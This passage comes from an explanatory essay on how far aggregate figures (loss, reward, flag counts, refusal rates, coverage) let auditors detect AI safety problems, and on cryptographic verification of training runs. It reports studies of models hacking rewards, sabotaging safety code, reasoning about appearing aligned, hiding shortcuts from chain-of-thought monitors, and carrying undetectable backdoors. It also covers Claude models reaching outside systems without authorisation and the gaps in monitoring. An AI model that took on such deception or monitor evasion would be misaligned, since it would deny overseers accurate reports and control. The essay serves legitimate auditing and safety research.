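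Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. Besides picking up harmless preferences, students became misaligned after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The student's loss measures how well it predicts the teacher's numbers. That task is nearly the same whether the teacher loves owls, loves cats or has no preference, so an auditor should expect nearly the same loss curve in each case. Breaking the loss down by subject wouldn't help, because the data is all numbers. This is an inference from how the experiment works, and a very careful comparison might find a small difference. But the auditor would need a run with an ordinary teacher to compare against, and a developer who suspected nothing would have no reason to do one.

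Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. It seems to need a teacher and a student built from the same model or very similar ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, pretraining and full fine-tuning may carry much less risk. However, the effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models when researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service works. An auditor would have to know the fine-tuning method and which model wrote the data to judge whether a model was at risk, and the invented page includes neither.

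### Rewards that rise with the problem

In reinforcement learning, developers also track average reward, which reward hacking can raise. The Decoder describes an OpenAI reasoning model that replaced 19 files in a software project with non-functional duplicates until all tests passed. OpenAI's researchers found two kinds of reward hacking that affected nearly all the training environments, and they had to fix the weaknesses by hand.

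In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when a model learns to cheat on coding tests, the harm can extend beyond bad software. They gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's real training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, its scores worsened on misalignment tests unrelated to the coding tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time. In about half of its responses to questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear aligned.

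The average reward would have risen as the model became more misaligned. It might have risen abruptly when the model discovered a hack, which could have made an auditor curious. But models also improve abruptly when they learn a real skill, and the reward would have levelled off either way.

In a further experiment, the Anthropic team added a line to the training prompt telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked more than 99% of the time, but its misalignment elsewhere was 75% to 90% lower, apparently because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor. An auditor who knew only the reward and the exact rate of hacking could not have told the much safer model from the more dangerous one.

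After ordinary safety training on chat-style examples, the misaligned model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer who averaged over mostly chat-style tests could therefore have reported a good score. The experiment shows that a model can earn a high reward and still be misaligned, but not how often this happens in commercial training, because the researchers made it more likely by teaching the model about hacks and choosing weak environments.

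### Google's misplaced penalty

A developer worried about reward hacking might count how often the model's output mentions it. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, often contains open statements such as a plan to get around a test, and monitoring it is one of the main ways developers catch cheating.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discloses that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Penalising a shortcut in the final answer discourages the shortcut, but a model can also avoid a penalty on its reasoning by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. A count of the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning can therefore fall even if the model takes as many as before.

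To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026; main figures quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Over the run, the frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

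If the run's summary page had included only the fall of 61%, it would have looked like a clear improvement. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks in some fixed number of attempts. An auditor who assumed that hacking had declined as much as talk of it would expect 39 at the end. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the true figure was about 126:

| Hacks per fixed number of attempts | Start of run | End of run |
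|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks that the model mentioned fell by only a tenth. Hacking-related words fell much more, perhaps because the model still mentioned many hacks but used fewer or milder words for them. If so, a search for particular words would miss some hacks that a careful reader would find.

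Google also did a comparison run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. Talk about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small, and the exact percentages may not carry over to a large model.

OpenAI had seen the same pattern earlier. According to The Decoder, its models responded to penalties on "bad thoughts" by hiding their intentions while continuing to exploit shortcuts. Not penalising the reasoning may not prevent this. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note on RL in toy environments, reports that when the researchers penalised a model for mentioning a form of cheating in its final output, the mention disappeared from its reasoning too. So an auditor who sees mentions of cheating decline needs to know what the developer penalised, and a statement that the developer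 never penalised reasoning would only partly answer that question.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In all of these experiments, someone who knew what to look for could demonstrate the problem by testing the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that this isn't always possible. In the paper's setting, a company trains a classifier for a client, such as a bank that wants to screen loan applications, and the client then wants to check the classifier.

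The paper's more general result covers a client who can query the model but can't look inside it. A malicious trainer can backdoor any model with a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer confirm that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The backdoored model gives its usual answer unless the input contains a valid signature. Anyone without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the clean and backdoored models differ.

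Any average that an auditor can compute by running the model is also a test for the backdoor. If the average differed between the two versions, computing it would distinguish them, which the theorem rules out. So reporting a test loss, an accuracy or a refusal rate to more decimal places would not help detect the backdoor, and neither would adding more tests of the same kind.

The result assumes a secure signature scheme, which requires that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any realistic computer to solve. It also assumes that the trainer is malicious and controls the finished model.

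A stronger result in the same paper covers a client who also has the weights and the training data. A trainer who must use a prescribed algorithm on prescribed data can still plant an undetectable backdoor by tampering with the random numbers used in training. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for certain simple models that learn from randomly chosen features of the input, so it doesn't follow that someone could do the same to a large language model trained in the usual way.

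*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison labelled training data cannot install a backdoor whose secret rule for triggers is too hard for a defender to learn. The model has to learn which inputs count as triggers from the attacker's labelled examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the rule the same way, by repeating the attacker's training.

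Kaneko confirmed this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the secret was as hard to find as the key in a standard cryptographic problem. The backdoors in the 2022 paper aren't subject to this limit because the trainer could tamper with the random numbers or the weights, which someone who only posts poisoned text on the internet can't do.

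This is encouraging for inspectors but doesn't help an auditor who has only averages. Kaneko's defender has the model's weights and inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The proof covers reconstructing a trigger rule from such examples, which Kaneko distinguishes from discovering that a backdoor exists. An auditor who trusts the staff but not the data can therefore expect more from an inspection than one who suspects the staff, but both need access to the model.

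### Averages that did reveal a problem

The researchers in these experiments did find the problems, and most of the figures they used were themselves averages:

| Problem | Average that revealed it | What someone needed to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor from 250 documents | Perplexity of the model's text after the trigger | The model and the trigger |
| Emergent misalignment | Harmlessness on questions outside the fine-tuning subject | The model and a reason to test other subjects |
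| Subliminal learning | How often the model names a given animal | The model and a guess about the trait |
| Silent reward hacking | Share of hacks missing from the written reasoning | Solutions and reasoning from many attempts |

Aggregate figures can still be useful. A developer could publish the share of silent reward hacks without exposing transcripts, and this would be far more informative than the average reward. For coding tasks, it could also publish the gap between scores on the tests used in training and on hidden tests that the model can't tamper with. A reward of 95% with a hidden-test score of 60% would be a strong sign of hacking. But someone inside the company has to suspect the problem and measure it, and the auditor has to trust the result.

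Some statistics that training software routinely produces may also give a warning. The gradient norm measures how strongly a batch pushes the model's weights to change, and it is an aggregate because it condenses a separate adjustment for each trainable weight into one number. Turner and colleagues (2025) found that the gradient norm peaked during fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment, around the time the direction of the learned change shifted. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that behaviour changed somewhat later than the peak, so in principle a developer could have stopped training before the model became broadly misaligned.

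These conditions favoured detection, because the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of harmful examples. In a run with only a few harmful documents, their contribution to the gradient would be mixed with that of millions of others. Gradient norms also rise for reasons unrelated to harmful data, such as an unusual batch or a learning rate that is too high. A peak would justify requesting the checkpoints on either side of it, but an auditor couldn't determine from the peak alone what had happened.

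Reporting the loss separately for each data source could expose crude poisoning. If one website contributed mostly gibberish, the loss on its text would be much higher than on text from similar sites. An attacker could avoid detection by spreading the poisoned documents over many sites or by writing fluent text. Programs with a subtle security hole may be as easy to predict as secure ones, in which case even the loss on the poisoned documents alone would look normal.

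A base model's loss carries some information about one dangerous property, the ability to reason without writing the reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining can do more unwritten reasoning. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all leading developers to publish the relationship in their own models. If the relationship is stable, an auditor could infer from a falling loss that monitoring the model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker safeguard. The loss wouldn't show whether the model uses unwritten reasoning to hide anything.

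OpenAI also studied how well models can control what appears in their written reasoning, which would help a model mislead a monitor. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control, but perplexity is measured before most of that training. The company describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that outsiders didn't know this when the model was released because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

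## What do deployment and internal-use totals reveal?

The invented page ends by reporting 2 billion conversations a month and 4,000 flagged incidents. Such figures describe what people do with a finished model, so they are more directly relevant to misuse than a loss curve is. Developers also keep totals on how their own staff use AI, and Anthropic published some of these in September 2026. The table lists the main kinds.

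| Total | Problem it could reveal | Problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Users and conversations | Use growing faster than the monitoring | What people used the model for |
| Refusals | A wave of harmful requests | Harmful requests that the model granted |
| Banned accounts | A large, clumsy campaign of misuse | A careful user who never sets off a check |
| Flagged transcripts | More of a misbehaviour that the monitor recognises | Anything the monitor overlooks or never reads |
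| Monitoring coverage | Systems on which no monitor runs | A monitor that reads everything and catches little |
| Share of research led by AI | Rapid automation of a laboratory's research | How much faster the research goes, and whether it is safe |
| Compute allocation | A shift from serving customers to building models | The purpose of any one experiment |

Refusal rates are hard to interpret because they depend on both what users request and how the model responds. Suppose 1% of requests are harmful, and the model refuses 90% of those and, by mistake, 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then refuses about 1% of all requests. If someone publishes a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around safety training, the model might refuse only half of the harmful requests, and the overall rate would drop to 0.6%. The rate would drop by the same amount if the model's behaviour didn't change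 but the number of harmful requests fell by nearly half.

The number of bans depends on the enforcement team as well as on the users. A team that doubles in size may ban twice as many accounts in a month even if misuse hasn't changed. One spammer with 10,000 automated accounts also adds far more to the total than one person who used a single account to plan an attack.

### How many incidents were there?

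Suppose a monitor reads 10 million transcripts, and staff confirm that 50 of its flags are real cases of misbehaviour. To estimate how many cases occurred, an auditor needs the monitor's catch rate, which is the share of real cases that it flags (statisticians call this recall):

real cases ≈ confirmed cases ÷ catch rate

A company could truthfully report that its monitor caught 50 cases whether the monitor catches 90% of cases or 5%. At 90%, there were about 56 cases and the monitor missed about 6. At 5%, there were 1,000 and it missed 950.

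Changes in the count are just as ambiguous. In the next example, the monitor reads only half of the transcripts at first and catches half of the cases in them. The count then doubles from 50 to 100 for four different reasons:

| What changed | Transcripts | Real cases | Share read | Catch rate | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 million | 200 | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Worse behaviour | 10 million | 400 | 50% | 50% | 100 |
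| More use | 20 million | 400 | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| Wider coverage | 10 million | 200 | 100% | 50% | 100 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 200 | 50% | 100% | 100 |

The model got worse in only one of these cases, and the monitoring improved in two. An auditor who also knows the number of transcripts, the share read and the catch rate can tell which one happened. A steady count can be misleading too. If a model misbehaves twice as often but hides it well enough to halve the catch rate, the company will confirm 50 cases again. Google's misplaced penalty, which taught a model to cheat without mentioning it, could have had roughly this effect on a monitor that searched for mentions of cheating.

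Small changes may be due to chance. A monthly count that averages 50 will vary by about 7 by chance, so a rise from 50 to 60 is no reason for alarm.

Raw flags are worse evidence than confirmed cases because some flags are false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 500,000 would produce 4,000 flags from the invented model's 2 billion conversations, enough to account for the entire published figure without any real incidents.

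A company can measure the catch rate by planting known cases among ordinary transcripts and counting how many the monitor flags. The test needs to be fairly large. If the monitor catches 18 of 20 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 68% to 99%, so 50 confirmed cases imply between 51 and 73 real ones. If it catches only 1 of 20, the interval runs from 0.13% to 25%, and the 50 confirmed cases imply between 200 and nearly 40,000 real ones. The planted cases also have to resemble the real ones, but testers can only plant misbehaviour they have thought of, and a monitor will probably do worse on other kinds.

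Auditors can estimate how many cases monitoring missed, without planting test cases, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two monitors work independently. The first finds 50 cases, the second finds 40, and 20 cases appear on both lists. The second monitor found 20 of the first one's 50, so its catch rate is about 40%, and its 40 cases imply a total of about 100. Together the monitors found 70, which leaves about 30 that neither caught. A company could publish the two counts and the overlap without exposing a transcript. But if both monitors tend to miss the same cases, as two copies of one language model might well do, the estimate will be too low.

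### The fourth incident

Anthropic's count of incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems changed in 2026 without any change in the models. In July the company disclosed three such incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

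Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the number of known incidents rose from three to four. The original search had missed a set of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed this in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, in that set. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude to examine more closely. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

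The rate fell from one incident in 47,000 transcripts to one in 120 million, although the number of incidents rose. Neither rate is much use for judging how dangerous the models were. Most of the added transcripts probably came from situations in which a model had no chance of reaching an outside system, so they enlarged the denominator without testing whether a model would attack one. An auditor would want the number of attempts in which a model had internet access and a reason to attack something.

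The wider search found all four known cases, which is reassuring but not conclusive. A search that catches only half of such cases would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the staff who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. Nobody could have seen the gap in the first total, and Anthropic discovered it because an outside group was about to read the transcripts.

### Clio and the smallest groups

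Flag counts cover only the problems that someone built a monitor to find. Clio, an Anthropic system, instead lets analysts see which subjects turn up in conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Claude reads the conversations in place of people. Claude first notes features of each conversation, such as topic and language, and leaves out private details. Clio then groups similar conversations, Claude writes a short description of each group, and the system arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse. According to Anthropic, Clio also hides any group with too few users or conversations, and Claude checks the descriptions for identifying details before a human sees them.

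Aggregation can reveal patterns that individual transcripts don't. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, so an inspector reading them one at a time might have passed them all. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety filters, which had flagged innocent questions about combat in *Dungeons & Dragons* and missed some harmful content when users asked for a translation.

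The minimum group size protects privacy, but it removes some of the conversations an auditor would most want to know about. Suppose the minimum is 100 conversations, and one person has 40 conversations about growing a dangerous pathogen. If nobody else asks about anything similar, the group is left out of the results. The rule can't make an exception for the would-be attacker because it depends only on group size, and 40 conversations about one person's rare illness would form a group of the same size.

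Sampling may remove such a group even earlier. An analysis of 1 million of the invented model's 2 billion monthly conversations includes one in 2,000, so it has about a 2% chance of containing any of those 40 conversations.

Anthropic also drops small groups in Anthropic Insights, a tool that lets outside partners choose the questions Claude answers about a sample of conversations. The partners receive descriptions of the groups and the number of conversations in each. It would be useful to also give them the total number of conversations in the dropped groups. If that total were 3% of the sample, the partners would at least know how much they weren't seeing. A total over thousands of small groups wouldn't identify anyone.

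Clio is suited to studying common behaviour and coordinated campaigns. To identify a lone attacker, a developer needs monitors that can trace a flag to an account, and an auditor needs to know how well those monitors work.

### Monitoring inside the company

Developers also monitor the AI agents that work for their own staff. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes monitoring that reviews transcripts afterward from measures that can stop an action before it happens, such as sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and blocking classifiers. A count of flagged transcripts comes from the afterward review, so an auditor can learn from it that something went wrong but not whether anyone could have prevented it.

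Coverage is the share of agents' activity that a monitor reviews. A company could truthfully report 99% coverage when the missing 1% is the activity of the agents with the most sensitive access. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says the report disclosed an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Nothing those agents did added to the number of flags. Coverage broken down by level of access would be much more likely to expose such a gap than a single percentage.

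In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave the view of METR, an outside organization, on Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

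METR read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples were enough to make the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They described their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report, without special access to logs or models.

This is a bad sign for anyone who has only the public version of such a document. Describing what a monitor misses also shows people how to evade it, so a responsible company has good reason to keep its worst examples private. If most companies do so, the public evidence will tend to make monitoring look better than it is, even when every published statement is true. By contrast, Anthropic made no redactions to METR's review, though it had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and METR kept all its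 conclusions.

### How much research does AI lead?

Many researchers worry that AI systems will take over building their successors, and that progress will then outrun human understanding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, proposes three measures to make this visible: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well the company can oversee and intervene in its agents' actions, and how it allocates its compute. It also includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown.

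The first measure distinguishes work on which AI collaborates from work that AI leads. Leading involves the more consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to Campbell (2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

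This kind of share depends on how the company divides up and weights the work. If Claude led 26 of 100 projects, but those projects took only 5% of the total hours, its share would be 26% by project count and 5% by hours. Someone also has to judge who led each project. The share is therefore more useful when tracked over time than as a single value. If a company measured it the same way every quarter and it rose from 26% to 50%, outsiders would have good evidence of rapid automation. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes in a November article, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is about as easy to hand over as the work Claude already leads, which may not be true.

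The share of work AI does doesn't translate directly into research speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, making research about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be much higher, because AI also speeds up the work people lead. It could be lower if AI's projects are ones nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. Output totals don't translate directly into speed either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in code per engineer, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

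Oversight of agents is getting harder to summarise because, as Wheatley notes, one agent may delegate dozens of tasks to sub-agents. A single employee request can therefore produce dozens of transcripts. If monitors read only the main agent's transcript, the company could report complete coverage if it counts requests, or a few per cent if it counts transcripts.

Compute allocation is the easiest of the three to check, since chips and electricity leave physical traces. Anthropic argues that this could make it an important tool in any agreement to slow down. A breakdown would also help explain unaccounted-for capacity, because outsiders could see how much went to customers and how much to research. But at this scale, even small rounding errors can hide a lot of compute. If a company with OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100 equivalents rounded each category to the nearest whole per cent, the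 rounding could conceal 8,700 chips. At the invented model's rate, those chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, three times the European threshold for systemic risk.

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited one such survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey this small. Even if all 15 respondents in a random sample said no, up to a fifth of the whole staff could still disagree, by the rule of three. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests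 of the model.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR later had much more direct access to the data when a small team spent eleven weeks, between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. The team received internal figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

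The published case relies mainly on Anthropic's capability index, the combination of many benchmarks that Kaplan later compared with loss. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
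| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

It is even harder to determine how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to AI, but thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also cautions that the result may not extend to messier work, because the benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers.

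Access to unreleased models changed what could be concluded about the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks the unreleased models make that argument untenable. He also says that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration before it began.

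Readers of the assessment can't check most of this. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than silence, because readers know the published benchmarks are only part of the case. Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what METR noted in the text.

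Publishing the redacted evidence wouldn't have settled the matter, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it. News coverage could easily omit that uncertainty. AP (2026), for example, opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August *Risk Report*. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator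 implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference mattered for the safety judgment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. An auditor with only the public sentence could not have distinguished an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 1.3.

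## How can an auditor check that the figures are true?

So far, we have assumed that every figure on the invented page is true. A real auditor would have to check three separate things. The first is whether each figure is accurate, for example whether pretraining took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second is whether the list of runs is complete, because a developer could describe one run perfectly and leave out another. The third is whether the model is safe.

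Researchers have developed good methods for checking that the figures are accurate and some weaker ones for checking that they are complete, but auditors can't use any of them to establish whether the model is safe. If someone had planted 250 poisoned documents in the training data, an auditor who repeated the run exactly would get the same figures and a model with the same backdoor.

### Committing to a run

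A developer can put a secret model on record without revealing it by publishing its hash. A hash function turns any file into a short string, typically 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to recover a large file from its string. If the developer publishes the hash of a checkpoint in March and gives the checkpoint to an auditor in June, the auditor can hash it and check whether it is the same file. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment.

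A commitment proves that the developer had the file in March. It doesn't prove that the file is what the developer says it is, since a file of random numbers has a hash too. Shavit's 2023 proposal for monitoring AI chips, from which much of the later work grew, therefore asks developers to keep a "training transcript". This is a record of a whole run, unlike the transcripts of a model's work that monitors read. It contains the settings, the training data in the order the model saw them, and a series of checkpoints. The same starting weights, data and settings lead to almost the same final weights, so an auditor can test the record by repeating parts of it:

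1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its code, settings and data.
2. During training, it saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and publishes the hash of each one.
3. Afterwards, the auditor picks some segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
4. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the auditor confirms that they match the hashes.
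5. The auditor trains the first checkpoint of each segment on its data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

The developer has to commit before it knows which segments the auditor will pick.

A thousand hashes are awkward to handle, so most schemes combine them in a Merkle tree. The developer hashes neighbouring pairs of hashes together, then repeats this with the results until one hash is left. Publishing that hash, called the root, commits the developer to every checkpoint. The developer can then show that a particular checkpoint was among the thousand by supplying only about ten other hashes.

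Storage is a bigger problem. At about 12 bytes per parameter, one full checkpoint of the invented model would take roughly 5 terabytes, and a thousand would take 5 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for scientists who train models, reduces the storage needed by having the scientist commit to all the checkpoints from one epoch (a pass through the data) with a single root, then keep only the segments drawn for checking.

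### Re-running a sample

Suppose the invented model's developer saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates, which divides pretraining into 1,000 segments. Re-running 20 of them would take 2% of the pretraining compute, or 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer had misreported a tenth of the segments, the auditor would have an 88% chance of picking at least one of them. If it had misreported a single segment, the chance would be 2%. Sampling is therefore much more likely to find widespread errors than isolated ones. Even this sample would take almost three quarters of the compute that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

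Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for tests that need little enough compute to run on every segment. They call their goal proof-of-training-data, a procedure for convincing an auditor which data produced a given set of weights. Their main test works because a language model predicts a document unusually well just after training on it, and the advantage then fades. If the developer says it trained on certain documents between checkpoints 9 and 10, the loss on those documents should drop more at checkpoint 10 than the loss on documents the model never saw. The auditor can look for this drop by running the model on 1% of the documents, without doing any training.

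The developer also ties the random choices in training to the data by hashing the dataset and using the result as the seed that determines the starting weights and the order of the documents. If someone later altered a single bit of one document, the seed would change, the order would be completely different, and the altered dataset would no longer match the checkpoints.

These new tests add as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting the re-running that the auditor still needs to do for any suspicious segment. In one experiment, the researchers added undeclared computer code to a single segment, equal to 5% of its data. The memory test missed the code because an auditor can only test documents the developer has declared, but re-running the segment exposed it.

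The main experiments used a language model with 124 million parameters. Encouragingly, the memory effect was clearer in a model with a billion parameters, though it seemed to weaken near the end of training. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure. They also say that the tests can't detect a backdoor, which may need very little data, and don't apply to reinforcement learning (RL), where the data don't exist until the model produces them. This last limitation is serious because RL accounts for a fifth of the invented model's compute and is the stage at which reward hacking appears.

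An auditor who re-runs training also needs the developer's data, weights and code. Shavit proposes doing this on a small computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer brings in its files, which must match the published hashes, and the auditor learns only whether the checks succeeded. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that re-running parts of the training in such a setting could verify practically every property of a training run, including the model's architecture, settings and data.

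### When two honest computers disagree

Two computers that correctly run the same training usually end up with slightly different weights because of rounding. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the machine adds from left to right, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Different chips add in different orders, and the differences grow over many updates. An auditor who compares the weights therefore has to decide how large a difference to accept.

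*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) eliminated the discrepancies for two small models. The developer calculates with more digits than the model needs and then rounds, which removes most of the differences. Some numbers fall so close to a rounding boundary that two chips might round them in opposite directions. The developer logs which way it rounded these, and the auditor follows the log. With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor.

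The scheme is "optimistic" because everyone accepts the developer's result unless an auditor challenges it. To challenge it, the auditor repeats the run and compares final hashes. If they differ, the two sides compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With a thousand checkpoints, about ten comparisons identify the segment where the runs first differ. A judge can then settle the dispute by re-running that one segment. The weakness is that the auditor must repeat the whole run to make a challenge, which for the invented model would take another 100 days on 44,000 chips.

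Exact replay has since reached larger models. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) presents a 1.6-billion-parameter language model whose every training step anyone can repeat, bit for bit, on ordinary hardware. The software makes all chips add numbers in the same order, which slows training somewhat, and feeds the model the same data in the same order however many machines take part. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so the developers plan to have many people check a few steps each. An undeclared document in any of those steps would change the result, and even a small change would show because the results must match exactly. The developers published all their data and checkpoints, which a commercial laboratory wouldn't do, but the same arithmetic would work in a private cluster.

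Some methods do not require exact agreement. *OVIG* (2026) compares the gradients that the developer and the auditor calculate, and uses experiments to set a limit on how far the two can differ when the developer is honest.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) shifts more of the work onto the developer. At every update, the developer's software adds a compact fingerprint of the weights and data to a signed record, in which each entry is linked to the previous one. It also replays a few randomly chosen updates. An auditor can check this record with little computation and can ask whether a particular document was in the training data. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as it did without the record. The fast version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the record, so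 an auditor still has to trust a program on the developer's machines.

These low overheads alone hardly explain why large developers don't keep such records. But the invented model is 200 times larger than the biggest of these examples, and nobody has shown that the methods work at that size.

### Proof without re-running

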